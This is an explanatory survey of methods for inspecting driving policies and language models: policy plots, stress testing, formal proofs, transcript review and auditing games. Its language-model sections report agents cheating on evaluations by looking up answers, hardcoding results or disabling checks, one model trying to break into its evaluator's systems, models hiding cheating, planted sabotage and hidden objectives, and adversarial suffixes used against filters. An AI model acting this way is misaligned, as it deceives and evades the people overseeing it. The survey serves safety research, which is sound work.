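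Glyphs show the action at every velocity but not its consequences. Heat maps complement them by showing how serious a weakness is, though they don't show which action is wrong, and these maps covered only cars starting from rest. Groß and colleagues extended *TraceVis*, a tool from the German research centre CPEC that displays crash probabilities together with individual runs. According to CPEC's *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, the centre's researchers have also used the probabilities to focus further training on weak regions, which improved the resulting policies.

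### What students found in recorded traffic

No plot can show the complete policy when there are other cars, because each car adds a position and a velocity. On the smallest of the three maps in the glyph study, which has 233 free cells, three other cars can be arranged in about 2 million ways, even ignoring their velocities. The plot could be different for each arrangement.

When Gros and colleagues added traffic to Racetrack in 2025, they switched from plotting the policy's decisions to plotting what happened in a set of recorded runs. Other cars enter at random, keep to the right and move one cell per step. A route planner chooses the streets, so the policy only has to avoid accidents. The tool treats a state as critical if the car will crash within three steps unless it or another car changes velocity. At each position on the map, the tool draws four rings. The innermost shows crashes,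 and the others show near-crashes one, two and three steps away. Each ring's colour shows how many such states the runs contain. Users can filter the states by speed or amount of traffic, then open a single run and step through it.

The rings show counts rather than rates. If ten of the 1,000 runs through a junction crash there, its inner ring looks worse than the inner ring at a corner where five of ten runs crash. A user has to check how many runs passed through each place before deciding where the policy drives badly.

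The user study had 68 participants, all students recruited on campus and paid €20. Half used the full tool. The other half saw the same kind of runs and their outcomes, with marks where a random event had interfered, but without the rings, velocities or highlighted critical states.

In the first task, participants had 20 minutes to classify seven situations. They decided, for example, whether an accident was avoidable, unavoidable or due to a random event such as skidding, or whether a near-crash had ended well because of the policy or by luck. The tool group did better on five of the six questions for which the paper gives results, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The introduction nevertheless presents better classification as one of the study's findings. The tool may still have helped with this task, because with 34 people in each group, even a difference between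 40% and 60% correct on one question would not have been significant.

In the second task, participants had 30 minutes to find one example of each of the seven kinds of situation and explain why it fit. Compared with the other group, the tool group gave about 15% more correct answers. It correctly explained 90% of those answers, a 22% improvement. These differences were significant at the 99% level.

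This is the best evidence so far that a picture helps people examine a driving policy, but the task suited the tool. The tool highlighted critical states using the same definition that participants had to apply, and it could filter for them. The study therefore shows that the tool helps people find situations they have been told to look for. The study did not test whether they would notice something nobody had described, which is supposed to be the strength of inspection. Everyone worked from recorded runs, so they could find only situations that had occurred in those runs.

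Some of the categories were also hard to tell apart. The paper labels its printed example an unavoidable accident in one place and an accident caused by noise in another. This may be a mistake, but a car that skids into a position where it can't avoid a crash fits both descriptions.

### Searching for a crash at a pedestrian crossing

Adversarial search generates new runs and steers them towards failure, so it doesn't depend on a fixed set of recordings. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method, previously used on aircraft, to an automated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes the set-up, in which the adversary controls each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. That takes six numbers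 per pedestrian at every step, or 300 for one pedestrian over 50 steps.

A policy plot can show correct braking for every pedestrian position and still miss collisions caused by sensor errors, because the car brakes for the position it perceives. If the sensors repeatedly place a pedestrian further from the car's path than the pedestrian is, the car may hit them even though each decision was sensible for the perceived position. A search that controls the sensor errors can find a sequence of errors that causes such a collision.

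In the study, deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more probable than those found by the tree search used for aircraft, and it found them more efficiently. The tree search had therefore missed the most probable failure, which is the risk in using its result as an upper bound.

Early versions also covered few starting conditions. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain that their previous method needed access to the simulation's internal state and a separate search for every starting condition. Their new method solved versions of the crossing problem that had been intractable. A heat map, by contrast, covers every starting cell, though only on a problem as small as Racetrack.

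### Crashes that another policy would have avoided

Searches of this kind also count crashes that no driver could prevent, such as when a pedestrian steps out at the last moment. Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues object to this in *Debugging a Policy* and count a state as a bug only if some other policy would do better from there, as with the safeable regions for ACAS X.

Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) turned the idea into an automatic procedure in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. The procedure begins with fuzzing, a software-testing method that tries many varied inputs to make a program fail. It runs the policy and, wherever chance could lead to several outcomes, favours those that look closest to failure. Once it has an unsafe run, it works backwards through the states and checks whether a different policy would have stayed safe from each one. The fault is the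 decision that took the system from a state where safety was still possible to one where it wasn't. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025) applies a kind of fuzzing to both driving and aircraft collision avoidance.

In one of the test problems, a truck must not drive past the end of a line. Suppose its brakes always work, it is moving at three cells per step, and six cells remain. If it holds its speed, it moves three cells and can still stop in the last three. If it accelerates, it moves four cells and has two left, but it will move three on the next step even if it brakes immediately. The accident happens on that step, but the fault is the earlier decision to accelerate. A plot of position against speed could show this fault if it marked the edge of the safe region. With several cars and many variables, there is no such plot, but the backwards check works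 in the same way.

Jain and colleagues found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and usually exactly one. This is not a fault rate for driving policies, because most of the test problems did not involve cars, and the team deliberately chose unsafe policies from among those it trained itself.

The check took a fraction of a second for almost every state. But Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, proved that the best of the earlier algorithms can take exponential time. In their example, a 30-layer problem has only 62 states, but the algorithm has to follow more than a billion paths. Their replacement starts from a given policy and changes it as little as possible until it is safe. It avoids the exponential worst case and is about as fast on the original problems.

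The definition of safety is strict, because an alternative policy has to avoid a crash whatever the random outcomes. On a slippery Racetrack map, every attempt to brake or steer could fail. A moving car would therefore count as unsafe unless it was already coasting to the goal, and the decision to set off would often count as the fault. On such maps, it is more useful to compare crash probabilities with those of the best possible driver, as Gros, Hermanns and colleagues did.

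The analysis also does not cover whether the car makes progress, so a policy that never moves the car would pass because it never causes a crash. The glyph tool was good at exposing policies that fail to move the car.

Realistic driving simulators have too many possible states for a full check, so researchers use simpler tests of whether a crash was avoidable. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) replays each crash with the tested car braking along its original path. The crash was avoidable if braking prevents it, though steering might have prevented some of the others. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) checks whether, at some moment before the crash, the car had enough room to stop or at least 5 metres of space to the side. By this measure, 40% of the crashes it found with a simulator's built-in autopilot were avoidable, compared with 84%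 for a learned controller in the same set-up. In *ReactBench-AD* (2026), where an obstacle appears in the car's path, braking at up to 8 m/s² could not prevent 22% to 28% of the collisions tested with half a second's warning.

### A highway driver with flawless test results

Formal verification has also found avoidable crashes that ordinary testing missed. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied a network that drives behind another car in a single lane. It chooses between braking, holding its speed and accelerating. They first proved which decisions are safe. If both cars brake, the one behind must still stop in time, so the gap between them must be more than

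v²/2b − u²/2B + L

where v is the speed of the car behind and b is the braking it can rely on, u and B are the speed and maximum braking of the car in front, and L is the length of a car. At 30 m/s behind a car doing 20 m/s, with both braking at 5 m/s², the gap has to be more than 50 metres plus a car length.

The network performed flawlessly in its simulator, but a verifier found 14,917 regions in which the network made an unsafe decision. Starting the simulator from points in those regions produced 538 crashes with normal traffic, and braking would have prevented every one. When the car in front braked hard, there were 3,593 crashes. Prebet and colleagues traced the problem largely to the simulator, in which cars in front rarely braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn to respond.

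They then trained a second network with more emergency braking. It had no crashes in 1,000 tests with a hard-braking car in front, but the verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions. These led to 8,713 crashes under the same kind of braking. In 40 of them, the car would have crashed even if it had braked at once, which contradicted the proof. This happened because the simulator moved the cars in steps that were too coarse. With finer steps, braking at once avoided those crashes, but almost all of them still happened when the network was driving.

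Recorded runs from the original tests would have contained none of these crashes, so a display like the one for Racetrack traffic would not have revealed the problem. A policy plot might have, if it showed the gap on one axis, the network's speed on the other and a line marking the safe distance at each speed. A large area of "accelerate" on the unsafe side of the line would stand out, although someone would have had to derive the line first.

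Prebet and colleagues found a different fault through what they call a manual analysis of the networks that came with the case study. According to the written specification, the "brake" action always slowed a moving car. In the supplied networks, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and the software then adjusted the car's speed to match. If the car was doing 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" reduced the target to 15 and the car sped up. A policy plot would have shown "brake" wherever braking was appropriate, and a proof based on the specification would have assumed that the car slowed down. Prebet and colleagues trained their own networks with a brake action that worked as specified.

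## Language models: the nearest equivalents of a policy plot

A language model also maps situations to actions. The situation is the *prompt*, all the text the model has received so far, and the action is the text it writes next. But nobody can draw a slice of this policy the way engineers draw a slice of ACAS Xu's.

Range, speed and time are numbers with a natural order. An intruder 5,000 feet away usually calls for the same advisory as one at 4,900 or 5,100 feet. Each point on a plot is therefore some evidence about the points around it, and each slice about the next. Text has no such axes. "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" and "Is this mushroom unsafe to eat?" differ by two letters and need opposite answers, while two requests for the same recipe may share almost no words. Software can convert prompts into lists of numbers that put similar meanings close together, but these lists are long,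 and most points between two prompts don't correspond to any text.

There are also far more prompts than aircraft states. Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, builds text from about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so there are roughly 10¹⁰² possible prompts of 20 tokens. The five ACAS Xu tables that Boniol and colleagues compressed have about 450 million states in total. A language model also has no fixed list of advisories, so someone has to sort each answer into a category before a plot can assign it a colour. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so one prompt can produce several answers.

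### Plots of a language model sorting points

Researchers can draw a true policy plot of a language model by giving it a task with two numerical inputs. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) did this in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They studied *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without further training. Each prompt listed points described by two numbers and labelled with one of two class names, then ended with an unlabelled point. The plot coloured that point according to the label to which the model gave the higher probability. A grid of 50 by 50 points took 2,500 queries.

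In the simplest task, a straight line separated the two classes, so a good plot would have two plain regions. Conventional classifiers produced roughly that. The language models, including GPT-4o, produced fragmented regions with ragged edges, even with 128 examples in the prompt. Larger models were generally more accurate, but their plots were not clearly smoother.

The fragmentation barely showed in the test scores. With more examples, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B rose about as fast as that of the conventional classifiers. Llama-2-7B's regions stayed fragmented from 8 examples to 256. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the 100 test points came from the same clusters as the examples, while the grid also covered the space around them. Inspecting the plots revealed stray patches of the wrong colour, a fault that none of the aircraft studies reported finding.

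A plot can't show the effects of anything it holds fixed. When Zhao and colleagues shuffled the same 32 examples, the regions changed shape with each new order. There are about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, and they have no natural ranking, so an engineer can't choose ten evenly spaced ones as with headings or speeds. Swapping the class names "Foo" and "Bar" flipped predictions, although the names meant nothing in the task. Storing Llama-2-7B's parameters less precisely, in 4 bits instead of 8, changed the colour in areas where the model had given the two classes nearly equal probabilities.

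Training the model on 1,000 similar tasks made the plots smoother, provided that it changed the earlier layers and not just the last one. Further training on the 128 examples made no difference. The ragged edges are therefore avoidable, and newer models may well produce smoother plots. Few people use a language model to sort points on a plane, but Zhao and colleagues also found irregular boundaries when they projected written inputs, which are closer to normal use, onto two dimensions. However, a projection can place very different texts side by side, so an island in such a plot may be an artefact of the projection.

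### Grids of prompts

A grid can also have prompts or tasks along one side and models, or versions of the prompt, along the other. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. The team placed Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, in a fictional scenario where an AI has a chance to sabotage cancer research, and changed only the AI's name. The model misbehaved considerably more often under randomly chosen names than under the name Claude. A developer who had tested only the usual name would have underestimated the problem, like someone who judged the textbook's simple policy from its level-flight slice alone.

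Such a comparison works because only one thing changes. But the rows and columns of these grids usually have no order, so shuffling them would lose no information. A patch of "climb" inside the "descend" region of a policy plot looks suspicious because of its surroundings, but a bad cell next to a good one in a grid of tasks doesn't, since the two tasks may be unrelated. There are also no intermediate values between rows, so two good results for different names don't imply a good result for a third.

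### Reading transcripts

Many language models now work as agents that run programs, search the web and edit files over many steps. Developers usually report the share of tasks an agent completes. The agent's *transcript*, or log, records the instructions, the model's written reasoning, and each command and its result. Reading transcripts resembles watching recorded runs of a driving policy, because the reader follows a whole episode instead of single decisions.

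Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that a score cannot replace log analysis. In one of their examples, OpenAI's o3 model considered deliberately doing badly on a test, then answered honestly. A model that had never considered this would get the same score for the same answer. Similarly, the small ACAS Xu networks had matching policy plots even though their margins differed.

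*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest collection of evidence. It reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine sets of tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, which cost about $40,000. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person would need roughly 125,000 hours, or about 60 working years, to read them, compared with 780 hours to look at every slice of the ACAS Xu tables. Skipping repeated text would shorten the reading time.

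They therefore used Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that uses language models to search transcripts for behaviour a user describes. They searched 1,634 transcripts from three of the task sets for six kinds of event, such as broken instructions, failed commands and shortcuts. In eight cases, an agent had found the correct answer online, in a public copy of the test or in a paper. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the checks. Some agents booking flights paid with the wrong credit card. Under typical scoring, that mistake counts the same as declining to answer, though it would matter more to a customer.

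Scores can also make agents look less capable than they are. In about 40% of the failed tasks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, Transluce's introduction to Docent, describes a hacking test in which GPT-4o kept calling software packages that weren't installed. Installing them raised its success rate from 68.6% to 78%. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, examines 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. A pass rate counts all of these attempts as failures, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the agents were unable to do the tasks.

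Transcripts can also expose faults in the test. Kapoor and colleagues found real test questions among the examples in one ready-made customer-service agent's prompt. They had already paid for the runs and had to discard the results.

### What readers of transcripts miss

Someone who reads only a sample of transcripts can easily miss rare behaviour. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built its own software to search old transcripts for cheating. The percentages below are from *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of CAISI. The last column gives the chance that 100 transcripts picked at random would include no case.

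| Test | How the agent cheated | Share of transcripts | Chance that 100 contain none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Found solutions online | 0.3% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Disabled the checks | 0.2% | 82% |
| CVE-Bench (hacking; internal version) | Crashed the server instead of using the intended flaw | 4.8% | 0.7% |

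Only two of the 11 models listed by CAISI had cases of cheating on Cybench, three for GPT-5 and one for o3, so a person reading Cybench transcripts from the other nine would have found no cheating.

Software can search every transcript, but it also misses cases, and it is hard to know how many. Kapoor and colleagues checked a sample of the logs that Docent had flagged, which shows how many flags were false but not how many cases Docent missed. Hamin and Edelman call their percentages lower bounds because their search could also miss cases. Kirgis and colleagues suggest deciding in advance whether false alarms or missed cases matter more. If the question is whether a coding agent ever deletes a database, the search should be as sensitive as possible, because people can easily rule out false alarms by hand.

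AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) also reports lower bounds. The institute estimated how much cheating its monitor would miss by testing it on cases that people had already identified. Every model it examined had tried to cheat on some hacking tasks, and the rate did not consistently rise or fall with capability. When asked afterwards, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either, so a reader has to check the commands an agent ran as well as its explanation.

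In one case, a setup error by AISI had made a task impossible to solve. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed and set off a security alert.

Like policy plots, transcripts can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. After failing a task repeatedly, GPT-4o began producing nonsense about "chestnut facts", which anyone is unlikely to have anticipated. Searching for six predefined kinds of event loses much of this advantage, as the tool for Racetrack traffic did. Transcripts also cover only the tasks that someone chose to run, however well people or software read them.

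### Searching for likely failures

*ASTPrompter* (2024) applies adaptive stress testing, the method that found near mid-air collisions with ACAS X, to language models. The state is the conversation so far. An adversarial language model writes the next message, and the model under test replies. A failure is a reply containing unsafe text, and the reward has the same parts as in the aircraft version.

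The likelihood term makes the search less likely to return gibberish that no user would type. The usual measure of likelihood is *perplexity*, which is lower when a language model gives the tokens in a text higher probabilities. If the model gives each token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If the geometric mean of the probabilities is one in 100,000, as it might be for gibberish, the perplexity is 100,000.

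The method carries over well to language models, because neither version needs ordered axes or access to the system's inner workings. But the aircraft adversary took its likelihoods from a model of recorded air traffic, while the language-model version uses perplexity, which measures how predictable a sentence is to a language model rather than how often people send it. Failure is also less clearly defined, because people can disagree about whether a reply is unsafe, whereas a simulator can measure whether two aircraft came too close.

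Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, searches more broadly. A person writes short *seed instructions*, each describing a situation to explore, and an auditing agent turns each one into a conversation with the target model. The agent can invent tools, make up their results and change the target's instructions. It can also return to an earlier point and try something else, much as the search on ACAS X could replay an encounter up to a chosen second. Another model then scores the transcripts so that people can read the most worrying ones first. Tests of 14 models with 111 seed instructions produced examples of deception, interference with oversight and cooperation with harmful requests.

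Petri's simulations can be unrealistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how easily its transcripts could be distinguished from real use. In tests for *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score without doing the intended work, Petri's average realism score was only 4.6%. Giving the auditing agent real instructions, tools and program code raised it to 32.8%. The target models' rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, which is some reassurance that low realism had not badly distorted that result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added other measures to improve realism, along with 70 new scenarios. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any developer.

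### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team plants a fault in a model and another team inspects the model to find it. No one has run such a game on aircraft policies, but language-model researchers have run several.

In the first, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed the scoring systems used in its training would favour, and to keep this goal secret. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the goal, and the one that didn't was the only team without access to the model's internals and training data.

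*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports how AI agents did in the same game. A single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the figure to 42%. Just four independent agents would have about the same chance of at least one success, so combining the findings may have lost much of the correct work. Searching the training data and examining the model's internals were the most useful tools for the agents too.

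The human teams did better, but there were only four of them, and nobody can play the game twice without knowing the answer. Agents can start afresh as often as needed. The agents' success rates may be too high, because the researchers had also used this game to develop them. The agents had trouble keeping track of long investigations, which is less of a problem for people.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested people and agents together. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. He was over 97% sure about each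 saboteur. Someone guessing at random, without knowing the number of saboteurs, would get all five right one time in 32.

The agent's reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two, and it almost always noted the sabotage when it scored and summarised individual transcripts. The evidence disappeared when the software combined thousands of transcripts into an average score and an overall summary. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 and the others average 3, the average is 3.06, hardly different from that of a harmless model. Colouring each point of a policy plot by the average over its hidden variables hides small faults in the same way.

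Bowman caught the other two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Some of the best leads came from a score for bizarre behaviour rather than the one for sabotage, which counts in favour of having people read the transcripts. But reading the worst cases also makes innocent models look suspicious, as worst-case colouring does. One of the two harmless versions had given a clearly false report while acting as a monitor, and Bowman could not rule out either version as a saboteur.

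These results come from one auditor in one game, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Both harmless models also misbehaved more than the versions Anthropic sells. Compared with a better-behaved model, all three saboteurs could have been identified from their average scores alone.

### Fifty-six models with hidden faults

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, self-promotion, opposing AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show each one. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and it succeeded if another model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour.

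| Tool available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, with summaries | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Having the model write a user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |

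The last three tools helped only because a second model generated many varied prompts for them. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat (34.5% to 35.0%). Agents tended to use a tool only five to ten times before going back to chatting. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from covering more possible situations, as plotting more slices would. The benefit was largest for models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It largely disappeared for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing.

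Petri's results depended on its seed instructions. In 64 attempts on models that deferred too much to users, the agent succeeded 41 times with Petri's transcripts and 17 times without. On models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, it succeeded 37 times with the transcripts and 60 times without. The seeds mostly described opportunities for sabotage, which had little to do with the planted behaviours. Similarly, an engineer who plotted only head-on encounters would miss faults that appear only in other encounters.

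Ordinary chat easily revealed behaviour that appeared in almost every answer, such as flattery, but often missed behaviour that needed a particular context. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Sheshadri and colleagues describe an agent that solved this case by having the model write messages as if it were the user. Some messages introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher, and when the agent sent them back, the model became effusive. In policy-plot terms, the agent had found which hidden variable to change.

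Tools that look inside a model sometimes revealed behaviour that chat missed. In one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the agent never found this behaviour through chat alone, but found it in 88% of attempts with a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words. Score plots similarly helped explain the cliff in the ACAS Xu table. But across all 56 models, the internal tools did worse than the best tools that only changed the prompts.

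Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the planted behaviour, and found that agents often failed to use that information when they had it. The agents followed false leads or mistook the planted behaviour for an ordinary quirk. Human inspectors make similar mistakes, but *AuditBench* included no human auditors, so it can't show whether humans or agents would make fewer.

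### When developers train on the test

A good result on a test is weaker evidence if the developer has trained the model on similar cases. *Teaching Claude Why* shows how large the difference can be.

Kutasov and colleagues used fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them on average. The team generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on responses in which the assistant did not misbehave, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and roughly tripling the training data reduced it to about 1%.

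Training on scenarios similar to the original test appeared to nearly eliminate misbehaviour on that test, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had some of this training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

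Another set of training data avoided the problem. In these conversations, the model advised a user who faced an ethical dilemma, so the model had no opportunity to misbehave. Three million tokens of this data worked as well on the original test as 85 million tokens of similar scenarios, and gave the best overall misbehaviour result on an older version of the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate on the original test was 19%.

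The equivalent for an aircraft would be to retrain a network on the few slices that inspectors always look at. Those plots would improve, but the rest of the policy might not. An aircraft engineer can check by plotting other slices or comparing the network with its table at every grid point. A language model has no complete grid or table of correct answers, so developers can only keep some tests out of training and make them as different as possible from the training data. Kutasov and colleagues did this, but they acknowledge that their audits cover a finite set of problems and can't rule out others.

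### Proofs about language models

Formal proofs about language models exist, but they cover much narrower claims than the proofs about ACAS X. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum levels of accuracy for small versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each network had a single layer and one task, to pick the largest number from a short list. The task has a finite set of inputs and an exact right answer for each, much like a logic table.

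Other proofs concern a safeguard around a model. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) considered attackers who add meaningless tokens to a harmful request to get it past a filter. If an attacker can add up to 20 tokens at the end, their method runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. One of these versions must be the original request, so if the filter catches that, the method catches the disguised one, whatever tokens were added. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter would miss even without the added tokens, requests that the attacker has reworded, or what the model writes.

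No published proof appears to cover how a full-size language model will behave across open-ended conversations. One obstacle is size: Reluplex ran out of time on some properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 parameters each, and Llama 3.3 70B has about five million times as many. Even with a faster verifier, someone would have to state the property to be proved. An engineer can write "never give 'clear of conflict' in this region" as a range for each input and a comparison between five scores. Nobody knows how to write "never deceive the user" that way, because both the prompts it covers and the answers it forbids depend on what the words mean.
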